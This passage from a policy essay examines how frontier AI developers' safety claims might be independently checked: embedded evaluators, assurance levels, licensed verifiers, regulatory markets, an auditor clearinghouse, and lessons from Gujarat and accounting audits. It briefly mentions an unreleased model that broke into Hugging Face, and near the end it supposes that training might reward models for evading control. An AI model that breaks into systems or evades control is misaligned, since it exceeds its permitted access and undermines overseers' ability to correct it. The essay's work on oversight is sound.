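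The other restriction stops Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce had discovered similar behaviour in an internal model, it could have told the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its full report, but it could not have told the public.

OpenAI's September principles would also give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Computer security researchers often do the same, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But the delay needs a limit, or a company could release a model before the public learns what is wrong with it.

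Under both companies' arrangements, the company decides what to do about a bad finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Reviewers do not necessarily need a veto. Gujarat's auditors could not close a factory, but the regulator that received their reports could. Britain's offshore regulator can similarly keep a platform shut.

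### Levels of assurance

Readers of a favourable review need to know how closely the reviewer could look. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

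The levels would make it harder for a company to present a limited review as a thorough one. Apollo Research's pilot goes beyond the first level in some ways, because its team will work inside OpenAI for four months and see training data. But if Apollo can publish an employee's statement only after OpenAI confirms it, Apollo's public conclusions still depend partly on OpenAI's word.

Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They think that auditors should choose their own metrics and that an audit's findings should expire automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

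The proposal includes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to remove an auditor's accreditation. This body could help check auditors' work, as repeat measurements did in Gujarat, for instance by redoing part of an audit or testing auditors with planted faults.

Many of the people behind the proposal have inside knowledge of the industry. Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before founding AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Other contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably carry out more audits if governments adopted the proposal. Their experience makes their advice more useful but is also a reason for someone else to set the final standards.

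### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a role for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by government to check developers' safety claims. Government could decide who was qualified to review models, and withdraw a licence from a verifier that did the job badly, without having to employ enough experts to review every model itself.

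Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it, and it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Independent verification has support in both parties. *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?* (2026), a blog post by the software company Airia, describes a June 2026 House draft, led by a Republican and a Democrat, that would require independent verification of large developers. Fathom, an organisation that supports the approach, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also converging on it. But companies that agree their claims should be verified may still disagree about who chooses the verifier.

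The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more general version, called regulatory markets. Government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy regulation from one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and government checks whether they achieve the required outcomes. Ball's worry that official rules become outdated applies less here, because a private regulator could change its tests without waiting for a legislature.

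The main danger is that private regulators will compete by being lenient. Many credit rating agencies have a similar problem because they are paid by the companies they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

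Government can counter this if it can measure outcomes. Suppose delivery robots overseen by one regulator injure 20 people in a million trips, and those overseen by another injure 60. The difference is too large to be chance, so government can act on it.

Catastrophes are too rare for government to judge regulators by whether one has occurred. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and a lax one allows 1 in 100. The strict regulator has a 99.5 per cent chance of a clean record after five years, and the lax one has a 95 per cent chance. Five clean years are therefore almost no help in telling them apart, and by then the lax one may have attracted most of the customers. Government would have to use something it could observe sooner, such as minor incidents or how often each regulator found planted faults.

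### Assigning reviewers from a pool

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. The company would still help pay for the audit, but it could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work.

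A plan in Tech Policy Press handles payment similarly. Companies would contribute to a shared fund run by an independent non-profit, which would set minimum qualifications for assessors and list approved methods.

The Federation's fee structure would be optional for companies. The companies most willing to join would probably be those with the least to hide, so the clearinghouse might never audit the ones that most needed it. Gujarat's factories, by contrast, had to submit audits, and the regulator could close any that didn't.

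A clearinghouse also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted assigned work than the researchers could use. Only a few organisations have reviewed frontier safety cases in detail, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a clearinghouse had three qualified auditors and one was busy, choosing at random between the other two would achieve little. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has noted a "substantial gap" between the demand for and the supply of people who can put responsible AI practices into effect.

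Strict rules on independence would worsen the shortage of reviewers. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one. A two-year waiting period would exclude some of the best reviewers until their experience was out of date. It might be better to accept some reviewers with ties to developers, disclose those ties and have two of them check the same work. Companies' money could help train new reviewers, but evaluators whose industry grew on Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending might be reluctant to offend those companies.

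People may also question whether the clearinghouse is neutral. The Federation argues for relying on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president, but its clearinghouse would also be federal. An administration that disliked a company could try to send it a hostile auditor, and one that owed a company a favour could try to send it a lenient one. Random assignment from a public list would make this harder, though someone would still decide which auditors were on the list. AI companies and safety campaigners might disagree over whether it included too many campaigners or too many consultants.

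### The comparison with accounting

Public companies in the United States choose and pay their own auditors, and investors still rely on audited accounts. This is the best argument that company-chosen reviewers can be independent enough, but that argument depends on the rest of the accounting system.

The auditor checks the accounts against the outside standards that Gallagher described. An independent board writes those standards under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. A committee of non-executive directors normally appoints the auditor. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them.

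Congress created that oversight board in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing. Congress still let companies choose their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended forcing companies to change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

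AI has no equivalent of the accounting rules. If a company could write its own definition of profit and count every customer enquiry as a sale, an auditor could honestly confirm that it had applied the definition correctly, but investors would learn very little. An audit like the one in Illinois, which checks whether a developer followed its own framework, has the same weakness even if the auditor has no financial ties to the developer.

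Brundage and colleagues try to avoid this by having auditors also compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice. The comparison would expose a developer whose tests were much weaker than its competitors', but not a weakness that all of them shared.

OpenAI's assessors can avoid part of the problem because they will examine claims about how models behave, as well as whether staff followed procedures. If Apollo Research finds that training rewarded models for evading control, it can report that OpenAI's claim was false without needing an agreed standard. But if it finds that the claims are mostly true and some risk remains, someone still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. At present OpenAI makes that decision, and it would still do so if the assessor were more independent.
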